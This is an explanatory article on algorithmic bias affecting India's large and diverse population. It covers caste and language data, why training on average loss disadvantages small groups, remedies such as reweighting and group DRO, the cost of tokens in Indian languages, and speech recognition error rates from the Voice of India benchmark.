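# Algorithmic bias in large and diverse populations: causes, measurement and governance

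## What algorithmic bias is and why population size and diversity matter

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically puts some groups of people at an unjustified disadvantage through how well it works for them, what it decides about them or how it depicts them. Researchers have found it in systems that recognise faces, score borrowers, transcribe speech and write text. It often affects people who appear rarely or inaccurately in the data used to build the system. India has about 1.4 billion people and lists 22 languages in its constitution. Few standard tests for bias cover caste, its system of hereditary rank.

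The definition depends on the word "unjustified". In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) start from a more neutral sense, a systematic deviation from some norm, which may be statistical, legal or moral. In their account, bias depends on how an algorithm is used as well as on its code. For example, a university might predict which applicants will get poor first-year grades. Using the prediction to reject those applicants may hurt minority students who face extra obstacles in their first year, while using it to offer tutoring may help them.

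A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whether or not it is justified. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one community and 45% from another, the disparity is 15 percentage points, and whether it amounts to bias depends on what explains it. Random error does not consistently favor or harm any group and evens out over many cases, whereas a biased system keeps erring against the same people.

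Bias also does not require intent. An engineer can leave caste out of the data and still build a system that disadvantages a caste. Indian law allows for this idea. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), which did not involve AI, the Supreme Court held that a government policy can discriminate unconstitutionally through its effect on women, even without proof of a discriminatory motive, as *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes.

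### Three kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types. Most of the Indian evidence concerns three of them: unequal performance (which they call quality-of-service harm), allocative harm and representational harm. These types are worth keeping apart because, as *Back to the Communities* (2025) argues, a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can obscure who gets hurt and how badly.

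Unequal performance means that a system makes more errors for one group than for another. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) reports that police stations in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars. Indian film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the service probably still made more mistakes with darker faces. This is an inference, because the paper lists an "accuracy gap" in facial recognition for several Indian groups but gives no error rates.

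An allocative harm occurs when a system wrongly denies a group some good, such as a loan, a job or a ration card. Many Indians have no credit history, so lending apps score them on their text messages, calls and contacts. Popular apps treated daily calls to one's parents and more than 58 stored contacts as signs of a good borrower. A researcher interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues had found women borrowing in male relatives' names because they believed the scoring was biased against women. It would be an allocative harm if the apps refused women who would repay, but the workaround is better evidence of what the women believed than of how often the apps refused them.

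A representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave language models surnames typical of higher and lower castes. The models associated the lower-caste names with menial work and less schooling. Such output doesn't by itself deny anyone a loan, but a hiring tool built on such a model could reject applicants because of the stereotype.

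### How models learn from data

A predictive model learns from past cases. A bank that wants to predict repayment collects records of earlier borrowers, each with features (income, occupation, postcode) and a known outcome (repaid or not). A learning algorithm gives each feature a weight, compares its predictions with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. It repeats this until the error barely falls. The bank then applies the final weights to new applicants.

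This procedure does not determine why a pattern exists. Fazelpour and Danks explain that if racism at a university held some students back, a model trained on the university's records will predict less success for similar students in future. Such records are also one-sided. A bank, for example, learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned away would have.

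A large language model (LLM) applies the same principle to text. Its developers split a very large body of text, much of it from the web, into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each token from those before it, and training adjusts billions of weights to make the correct token more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make it useful and to discourage offensive output. If certain surnames often appear near words about sweeping and others near words about medicine, the model becomes more likely to reproduce those associations, even if no line of code mentions caste. The later training may or may not suppress them.

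### Caste and language in India

Hindu scriptures describe four classes, or varnas (from highest to lowest, Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras). People whom the upper castes treated as "untouchable" were outside this scheme, and many of their descendants call themselves Dalits. The jati matters more in daily life. It is a community that people enter by birth and mostly marry within, often with a traditional occupation. There are thousands of jatis, and when Bhatt, Dev and colleagues tried to build tests for caste bias in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), they found that no authoritative source lists them all. Caste hierarchies also exist among South Asian Muslims and Christians.

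The Indian state uses four broad categories. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are mainly communities that once suffered untouchability. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities, whose members often call themselves Adivasis. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) are other groups that the government considers socially and educationally disadvantaged, and "General" covers everyone else. Governments use these categories to assign reservations (quotas in education and public employment). Research papers give conflicting population shares, so the safest figures are those the Census of India (2013) published from its 2011 count.

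| 2011 census | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 201.4 million | 104.3 million |
| Share of India's population | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| Share of rural population | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| Share of urban population | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Communities on the official lists | 1,241 | 705 |
| Highest share in a state or territory | Punjab, 31.9% | Lakshadweep, 94.8% |
| Lowest share where a list exists | Mizoram, 0.1% | Uttar Pradesh, 0.6% |

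The table has no row for OBCs because the census did not count them separately. A minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the census had collected data only on Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The remaining 74.8% of Indians are therefore OBC and General together, so the 40% OBC share that Sambasivan and colleagues give cannot come from this count.

Even the SC figure needs careful interpretation. Each state has its own list, valid only within that state, so a family can lose its recognised status by moving to another one. According to a Census of India note, the category covers only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, which leaves out Dalits who are Christian or Muslim.

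A group is under-represented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system serves. A dataset that matched urban India perfectly would under-represent Scheduled Tribes in a system for the whole country, because they would make up 2.8% of the data, a third of their national share.

Language also divides the population. Indians gave census takers 19,569 names for their mother tongues. Officials reduced these to 1,369 and then grouped them into 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each, according to the Census of India. The Eighth Schedule to the constitution lists 22 of the 121, which are known as "scheduled" languages. The Hans India (2018) reported that 96.71% of the population had a scheduled language as their mother tongue. The other 3.29% is about 40 million people.

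A language's scheduled status does not show how many people speak it. The Quint's *Dravidian Languages Now the Mother Tongue of Only 18.9% Indians* reports that Hindi was the mother tongue of 43.63% of Indians and Sanskrit of about 25,000 people, yet both are scheduled languages. Most people also cannot simply switch to a language that a system handles better, since just over a quarter of the population was bilingual, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011*.

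### What scale and diversity change

A group that makes up 5% of a population of 1.4 billion has 70 million members. If a system that everyone uses fails for 25% of them, it fails for 17.5 million people.

An average can hide this almost completely. If the system fails for 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%, or 6%, and the developer can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy. Most of the failures, 66.5 million, would fall outside the group, but each member's risk would still be five times that of anyone else. In a country of five million people, a system with the same error rates would fail 62,500 members of such a group. The bias is equally severe in India, but 280 times as many people need a correction.

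Diversity creates a separate problem because it gives auditors more groups to check. The official lists contain 1,946 SC and ST communities. If an unbiased system errs for 10% of people in every community, and an auditor tests it on 20 people from each, about 4% of the samples will show five or more errors by chance. About 84 communities would then appear to have error rates of 25% or higher, even though their true rate is 10%. The auditor can test far more people, which costs money, or merge communities into broad categories such as SC, which can hide a jati's high error rate within an acceptable average.

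### Do fairness methods transfer to India?

The best-known argument that they do not transfer intact comes from Sambasivan and colleagues, all then at Google Research. They interviewed 36 experts, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. Each had between 10 and 30 years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The researchers found them through direct approaches and personal contacts, and spoke to each for about an hour by video, in English. They also studied news reports, policy documents and AI deployments dating back to the 2009 launch of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. This design can show how bias might arise and what experienced observers worry about, but not how common any problem is. The team did not test any systems.

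They first argue that fairness statistics assume each record corresponds to one person, which is often untrue in India. Women borrow phones, so one number may represent several people. Male heads of household answer surveys on behalf of women, and surveyors record the answers as the women's. About half the population had no internet access at the time and left few digital traces. The data that is recorded can also be slanted. Several interviewees feared that middle-class users of women's safety apps were marking Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous, which could lead to heavier policing there.

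Interviewees also thought that developers held themselves to lower standards in India. They described intrusive products, little user research and hardly any way to complain. Some cities had Dalit sanitation workers wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera. Interviewees said that Indian AI engineers came mostly from privileged castes and had rarely faced discrimination themselves.

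The last premise is that India adopts AI with little scrutiny. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to call AI "exciting" and "mostly good for society". Interviewees said that technology reporters covered launches and investments more than effects, and that outsiders often could not examine even the outputs of government systems.

The paper concludes from these premises that methods developed around American race relations and civil rights law will not work unchanged in India. Those methods rely on resources India lacks, such as large public datasets that link names to groups. They also rely on legal ideas that India does not wholly share. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, while India's constitution provides for them. The authors warn that only adjusting a model's outputs for Indian groups could be "window dressing".

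A natural reply is that the statistics do not depend on race, since an error rate can be computed for Dalits as easily as for Black Americans once the groups are redefined. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced a widely used software toolkit for measuring bias, treats the choice of groups as specific to each application and includes caste among its examples. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* extends an American legal framework to India chiefly by adding caste to the list of characteristics.

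Bhatt and colleagues tested something close to this reply, and their results support half of it. They took sentences from Indian English text, swapped one caste term for another, and measured how the score from a standard sentiment classifier changed. The terms "obc" and "dalit" lowered the score, so the technique worked in an Indian setting. A second experiment, which looked for gender stereotypes in two language models, showed that American test materials were inadequate there. In tests with American first names, the model trained on more Indian data appeared the less biased of the two, but tests with Indian names revealed stereotyped associations that the American names had not. These are small, older models, but the need for local test materials does not depend on the models' age.

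Singh and colleagues object that redefining the groups is still not enough, because caste is a relationship between people as well as a label for each person. They had Google's Gemini generate 1,536 images of people with Indian names, alone and in pairs, eating, studying, working or praying. The paired images can show hierarchy between people, such as which of two worshippers leads the prayer. The researchers conclude that the images convey caste hierarchy through more than surnames and category labels. The study uses 16 names and relies on the researchers' own reading of the images, so it does not estimate how often bias occurs. But an auditor could count who leads the prayer across thousands of paired images, so statistics can still be useful if they also measure relationships between people.

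The reply is weakest against the complaints about developers and scrutiny. For example, even if a tracker worked equally well for every caste, it would still film the Dalit sanitation workers who had to wear it.

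## Why models serve under-represented groups worse

Most training procedures minimise a model's average loss, a score of how wrong its predictions are, and a small group contributes little to an average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a population as a mixture of groups. If group 1 supplies a share α₁ of the data and has an average loss of R₁, and so on for each of k groups, then:

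average loss = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₖRₖ

Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is the error rate. In the earlier example, the system errs for 25% of a minority with a 5% share and for 5% of everyone else, or 6% on average. Cutting the majority's error by one point lowers the average by 0.95 points. The minority's error would have to fall by 19 points, from 25% to 6%, to lower the average as much. Training will therefore favour a change that helps the majority by one point and hurts the minority by ten, because the average still falls by 0.45 points.

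Average error weights each group by its share of the data, so under-representation makes the imbalance worse. If Scheduled Tribes make up 8.6% of the data, matching their share of the national population, cutting everyone else's error by one point lowers the average as much as cutting theirs by about 11 points. If they make up 2.8%, their share of the urban population, the equivalent cut is about 35 points.

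This trade-off arises only when a model cannot fit both groups at once. Large neural networks can often fit every training example, yet they still serve small groups worse. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to identify types of bird, hair color and contradictions between sentences (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right, even for the worst-served group. On new examples from that group, their accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively, against averages of 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%. They had fitted the few training examples from small groups without learning a pattern that applied to new ones.

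### Four causes of the same gap

A 20-point gap can have at least four causes, which need different fixes. The simplest is too few examples. If a lender trains a model on data that includes only 40 borrowers from a community, the model's weights will depend heavily on which 40 they were.

The relation between inputs and outcomes may also differ between groups. A month without income might be a sign of financial trouble for a salaried clerk but not for a farmer who gets paid at harvest, so a single rule will misjudge one of them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls this outcome shift. Under covariate shift, by contrast, one group might have lower incomes than another, but a given income predicts the same outcome in both.

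Some groups' inputs are noisier. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), recordings of marginalised people come disproportionately from cheap equipment and echoing rooms. A poor connection can also garble speech. But noise need not produce a gap between rich and poor. In *Voice of India* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.42% on the clearest quarter of recordings to 23.44% on the least clear, but differences between income groups were small.

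Finally, the model may be too small for everything it has to learn. For example, adding languages to a model of fixed size can worsen its performance in the languages it already had, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Researchers commonly estimate this effect by splitting the model's loss, or prediction error, into a minimum that no model can beat, a part that shrinks with model size and a part that shrinks with training data. *ATLAS* (2025) estimates that the model-size part grows with the number of languages to the power of 0.11. Quadrupling the number of languages would therefore raise that part by about 16%, while the data part would fall by about 5% because training on one language can improve performance in others. In theory, the effect could be smaller still. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the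 space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, though its experiments still find a decline in performance.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested a way to add capacity with little extra computation. A mixture-of-experts model stores many sub-networks ("experts") but uses only a few of them for each token, in this case one per layer. When the researchers expanded training from 12 languages to 200, with equal text per language, the loss on the original 12 rose by 0.0796 in an ordinary model and by 0.0135 in one with 32 experts, an 83% smaller penalty. In a separate expansion from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to restore the original languages' average loss. At that point, only 18 of the 50 had returned to their earlier loss. A run with 2.32 times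 the computation restored all 50. The main experiments used at most 590 million weights per token, so the size of the penalty in much larger commercial models is uncertain.

### Telling the causes apart

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into variance (from small samples), model bias (from a model that cannot fit the group's pattern) and noise (which no model can remove using the available inputs). The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. Most of the following tests are based on this framework.

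| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Retrain on larger and larger samples | The group's error is still falling at the largest size |
| Different relation | Train a separate model for the group | The separate model makes fewer errors for the group |
| Noisier inputs | Compare groups at equal input quality, or add better measurements | The gap shrinks |
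| Limited capacity | Train a larger model on the same data | The gap shrinks |

When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from. Groups may therefore follow different patterns even when separate models perform worse.

Speech researchers can control the inputs more directly. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) discards recordings with too much background noise before comparing groups of speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a 2020 study of five commercial speech recognisers, which found that the accuracy gap between Black and white Americans was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases. That rules out word choice as the cause and points to the acoustic model, the part that interprets sounds. It doesn't show whether the acoustic model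 was trained on too few Black speakers or on poor recordings of them.

The most thorough diagnosis comes from a study of American credit scores. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked the credit files of 50 million consumers to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. A widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, then gave the groups different weights in a shared model. Neither step narrowed the gap much, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. The main cause was therefore unlikely to be an inflexible model or a difference between groups in how credit history relates to default. Differences in the files themselves, such as fewer recorded loans for the disadvantaged groups, explained about half the gap, and better modelling could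 not supply the missing information. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparity in mortgage approvals.

### How use can widen a gap

Thin credit files can perpetuate themselves, since someone who cannot get a loan today will have less of a record tomorrow. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a similar loop in products that people can abandon. In each round some users leave, newcomers arrive, and the developer retrains the model on whoever remains. In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves equals its error rate:

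next round's users = current users × (1 − error rate) + newcomers

If the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate, the group's size settles at the number of newcomers per round divided by that rate. Suppose 95 people from the majority and five from the minority join each round, with error rates of 5% and 25%. The majority settles at 1,900 users and the minority at 20, so the minority makes up 5% of newcomers but only about 1% of users. Cutting the majority's error rate by one percentage point would then reduce the average error across users as much as cutting the minority's by 95 points, which is more than the 25 points there are to cut.

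A group can become under-represented even when it starts out equal to the others. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. Chance left one with slightly fewer users, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group supplied almost no data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar result with a simulated recommender system in which new users were more likely to come from the larger group. One group ended up with 8.9% of users, although there was no initial bias against it. However, *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves that a recommender can keep both groups if their preferences are distinct enough for it to tell them apart.

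For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. Most said they had to keep adjusting their speech for voice technology, yet they were strongly willing to help improve it. All of them used the technology regularly, so the survey missed people who had given up on it. The paper cites another study in which about 76% of people who found the effort and worries excessive said they would never return to voice assistants.

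### When more data helps

If a group's only problem is too few examples, more data from that group should cure it. Chen and colleagues describe how error falls with the number of examples, n, as:

error = a × n⁻ᵇ + c

More data shrinks the first term but not c, which contains noise and any pattern the model cannot fit. In the researchers' test on US census records, a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. But their fitted curves imply that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points in missed high earners and eight in false alarms.

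New data often comes from a different source than the original training data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital and then added 1,000 from another. For one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Neither the number of a group's added records nor their share of the new data reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. The best results came from combining added data with calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs.

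Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, held the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. A group's under-representation in the earlier training data did not predict whether its share would affect accuracy. The distance between the model's internal representations of the groups was a better predictor, and developers can measure it before paying for more data. This could be useful to national data programmes, although the study covered only two-way classification.

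More data can also fail to fix the remaining causes. If the relation differs between groups, collecting more data from everyone in the same proportions reproduces the same compromise. If recordings are noisy, adding equally noisy ones will not restore the missing sounds, though clearer recordings might. More data may also only partly help when the model's capacity is limited. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines models that convert informal spelling into standard words. When one model served 12 languages, performance fell by about 52% with the total amount of training data capped, and still fell by about 40% when each language brought its own data. More records also don't correct label bias, where the recorded outcome is itself distorted.

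### Reweighting

Developers who cannot collect more data can change how much each example counts. In the 95-to-5 example, they could count every minority example 19 times, which would give both groups equal weight in the average error. But this adds no information about the minority, and as Tan and colleagues note, duplicating examples can lead a model to fit the quirks of those examples.

A widely used alternative sets weights by group and outcome together:

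weight = (group's share × outcome's share) ÷ share with both

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated reweighting when an illness really is more common in a small group. In one set-up, the group made up 20% of patients and 13.5% of its members were ill, against 10% of everyone else, giving an overall rate of 10.7%. Reweighting gives an ill member of the small group a weight of 10.7 ÷ 13.5, or 0.79, and an ill person outside it a weight of 1.07. The model therefore trains as if both groups had the same base rate (the share who are actually ill) and underestimates the small group's risk. Reweighting also leaves each group's total weight equal to its share of the data, so it does not correct the under-representation itself.

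The model missed six percentage points more of the ill people in the small group, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from serving this group worse. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would not notice the harm. The simulation assumed accurate records. If doctors had under-recorded the group's illness, the same weights could have partly corrected the error.

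### Training for the worst-served group

Another remedy replaces the average with a different target, the loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst. Sagawa and colleagues set out a procedure, known as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), that works roughly as follows:

1. Give every group an equal weight.
2. Draw some training examples and measure the loss for their groups.
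3. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and return to step 2.

On its own, group DRO did little for large networks, because they had already fitted nearly every training example and had almost no loss left to reweight. It worked when combined with early stopping or a penalty on large network weights. In the hair-color task, blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% under ordinary training to 88.3% with group DRO and early stopping, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

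Later results are less consistent. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) applied group DRO to speech recognition in sets of six languages. The gaps between languages were large even when each had one hour of training data. Plain group DRO raised the worst language's error in seven of 14 settings and the average error in all 14. One reason was that the loss grew with the length of a recording, so Spanish, which had many long recordings, received a large weight although the models already recognised it well. *CTC-DRO* grouped recordings into batches of equal duration and slowed the growth of weights that were already large. In the best case, this cut the error rate for Cantonese characters from 97.2% to a still high 51.4%. It also lowered the average error in 13 of the 14 settings, so helping the worst-served language need not hurt the rest.

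Other tests found that a better score for the worst group can hide worse performance elsewhere. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO reduced the average loss across groups but lowered two measures of task performance by 2.11 and 1.35 points. A modified version raised both by 1.13 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on one artificial image task, the share of minority examples answered correctly rose from almost none to about half, but accuracy for the majority fell.

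The choice of groups also affects how well bias mitigation works, as *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found on four datasets. Training that treats the Scheduled Castes as one group could still neglect a small jati within it. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, but Indian datasets rarely record caste.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a version that needs no labels, because it gives more weight to any example with a high loss. They tested it on an autocomplete system by having crowd workers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English. The share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85% for the African-American English tweets and fell slightly for the Standard American English ones. They considered the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the people it prioritises may not belong to the groups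 that have faced discrimination. Corrupted records also produce high losses, and the method cannot distinguish them from examples from a minority group.

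## Unequal performance across languages and regions

Indian datasets rarely record caste, but a person's language is usually obvious from what they write or say, so researchers can measure gaps between languages directly. The gaps begin when a language model splits text into tokens, before it predicts anything.

### Tokens and what they cost

Most developers build their list of tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample. They add that pair to the list as a new token and repeat until the list reaches a set size, such as 200,000. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in other scripts stay split into several. Text in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, also starts as more pieces, because each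 character takes three bytes while an English letter takes one.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that exist in English and 24 Indian languages. With the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, an average sentence took 26 tokens in English, 47 in Marathi, 131 in Odia and 358 in Santali. Businesses that build on these models pay per token, so the same sentence costs 1.8 times as much in Marathi as in English and five times as much in Odia. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take into account at once. A window that just holds a 100-page report in English would hold about 55 pages of it in Marathi, 20 in Odia and seven in Santali.

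Short everyday sentences can hide the difference in token counts between languages. For example, the Marathi for "I am going to the market today" (मी आज बाजारात जात आहे) takes only six tokens, about as many as the English.

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text could need up to 15 times more tokens in one language than in another. Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap for most Indian languages. The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every token of English.

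| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokeniser cut the ratio of Hindi to English tokens for the same text to a third of its previous level, but slightly raised the ratio for Santali. The low ratios for Sarvam 105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, show that most of the extra tokens result from how developers build the tokeniser and few from the languages themselves. The study excludes Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google do not publish their tokenisers.

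Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a customer-support chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations. On GPT-4o, the bill was ₹56,640 in English, ₹102,829 in Marathi and ₹283,601 in Odia. They assumed that the whole conversation grows in proportion to the token count, so the gap would be smaller if each conversation included a long fixed instruction in English. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of language. On Sarvam 105B, the Odia chatbot would cost about ₹5,100 a month, less than a tenth of the bill for the English one on GPT-4o.

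Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters. Compared with Devanagari, this reduces the number of tokens by 60% with GPT-4's tokeniser, but increases it by 8% with GPT-4o's and by 23% with Sarvam 105B's. People who started using Latin letters to save money on an older model may now be paying more than they would with Devanagari.

### How well models answer in Indian languages

The best models score almost as well on translated exam questions as on the English originals. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% of its English score in Hindi and 99.2% in Bengali. A 2025 version of the page put Claude Opus 4 at 96.7% and 95.2%, but used a different translation of the questions. The gap with English remains wider for cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6% in Hindi, 95.4% in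 Bengali and 87.0% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, an independent comparison, gives the top models of early 2026 scores of 91 to 94 in Hindi.

Hindi and Bengali are the only Indian languages in Anthropic's table, and both have far more text online than Santali or Bodo. When Anthropic announced its partnerships in India, it acknowledged that models still perform better in English and said it had been collecting better training data in ten Indian languages.

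Translated exams also contain little about India. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test meant to fill that gap. Indian experts, 261 in all, wrote its 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, law and literature, in 12 languages including English and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English). The experts listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model scores answers against that list. According to Adda247's *IndQA*, GPT-5 scored 34.9% at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3% and GPT-4o 20.3%, with the best results in Hindi and Hinglish. Newer models have since replaced all three.

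These scores are low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. The company notes that this may also put its models at a disadvantage against competitors. Each language has its own questions, so a low score in Odia might mean only that the Odia experts wrote harder ones. OpenAI therefore warns against using the test to rank languages.

Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, avoided that problem by putting the same questions to models in every language. They took 3,471 short factual questions about India from textbooks and exam guides and had GPT-5.4 Mini translate them. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2% correctly in English, 66.9% in Hindi, 60.7% in Marathi and 58.1% in Gujarati. Sarvam 30B, which trained heavily on Indian-language text, answered 48.7% correctly in English, and its scores by subject imply about 39% in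 Hindi, 35% in Marathi and 41% in Gujarati. It scored lower than Gemma in all four languages despite having the same efficient tokeniser as Sarvam 105B, so needing fewer tokens doesn't guarantee better answers.

Some of the study's other results look unreliable. It reports that Gemma scored 70.1% in Assamese and 64.9% in Tamil on 153 commercial-studies questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 153 gives either percentage.

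### The Voice of India speech benchmark

Gaps between languages are much larger in speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words spoken

If someone says ten words and the transcript has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word, the word error rate (WER) is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds long passages that nobody said.

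*Voice of India*, released in April 2026 by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the media platform Josh Talks, gives the most detailed picture. Paid volunteers held unscripted online conversations in pairs about everyday topics. The team grouped India's districts into 139 clusters with similar geography and dialect, and sampled speech from each in proportion to its population in the 2011 census. The final set has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. The researchers used it to test 14 speech recognition systems, 11 of them commercial. The table shows the word error rate (WER) of three leading systems that cover all 15 languages.

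| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Indic Conformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Urdu | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Marathi | 9.4% | 10.7% | 13.1% |
| Punjabi | 11.2% | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| Assamese | 12.7% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Gujarati | 12.8% | 15.8% | 18.0% |
| Odia | 14.0% | 20.9% | 14.4% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| Kannada | 16.3% | 19.9% | 21.4% |
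| Chhattisgarhi | 17.6% | 17.2% | 31.6% |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.7% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 35.4% |
| Maithili | 24.8% | 25.6% | 24.7% |

Sarvam Audio had the lowest or joint lowest word error rate in 12 languages, but its rate in Maithili was still five times its rate in Hindi. The researchers treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in every language. GPT-4o Transcribe did far worse than Sarvam Audio, with error rates of 33.9% in Hindi and over 94% in Assamese, Gujarati and Malayalam. Its smaller version reached 295.9% in Gujarati, or almost three errors for every word spoken. The researchers attribute the most extreme results to systems that misidentified the language or generated text that was not in the audio.

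The researchers also mapped the average error of four systems by district. It ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most of the Hindi-speaking north was below 10%, while Kerala, interior Karnataka and north Bihar were much higher. Migrants fared worst, with error rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region. The whole benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, spread over 67 districts, so this result must rest on very few people.

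Differences between social groups were small by comparison. The systems did slightly better with women than with men, and with people over 45 than with those aged 18 to 22. Error rates were slightly higher for richer speakers than for poorer ones, perhaps because richer speakers mixed in more English. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, error rates differed by less than 2% between income groups.

### Who took part and who wrote the transcripts

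The small income gap may not hold for the poorest Indians. Contributors needed a phone and an internet connection, and had to pass a screening task. The researchers then discarded recordings with poor sound, which removed the cases in which a cheap phone would do the most harm. They also filtered out recordings in the wrong language, using software that could mistake a strong dialect for another language. The researchers favoured passages with rare words, which made the test harder.

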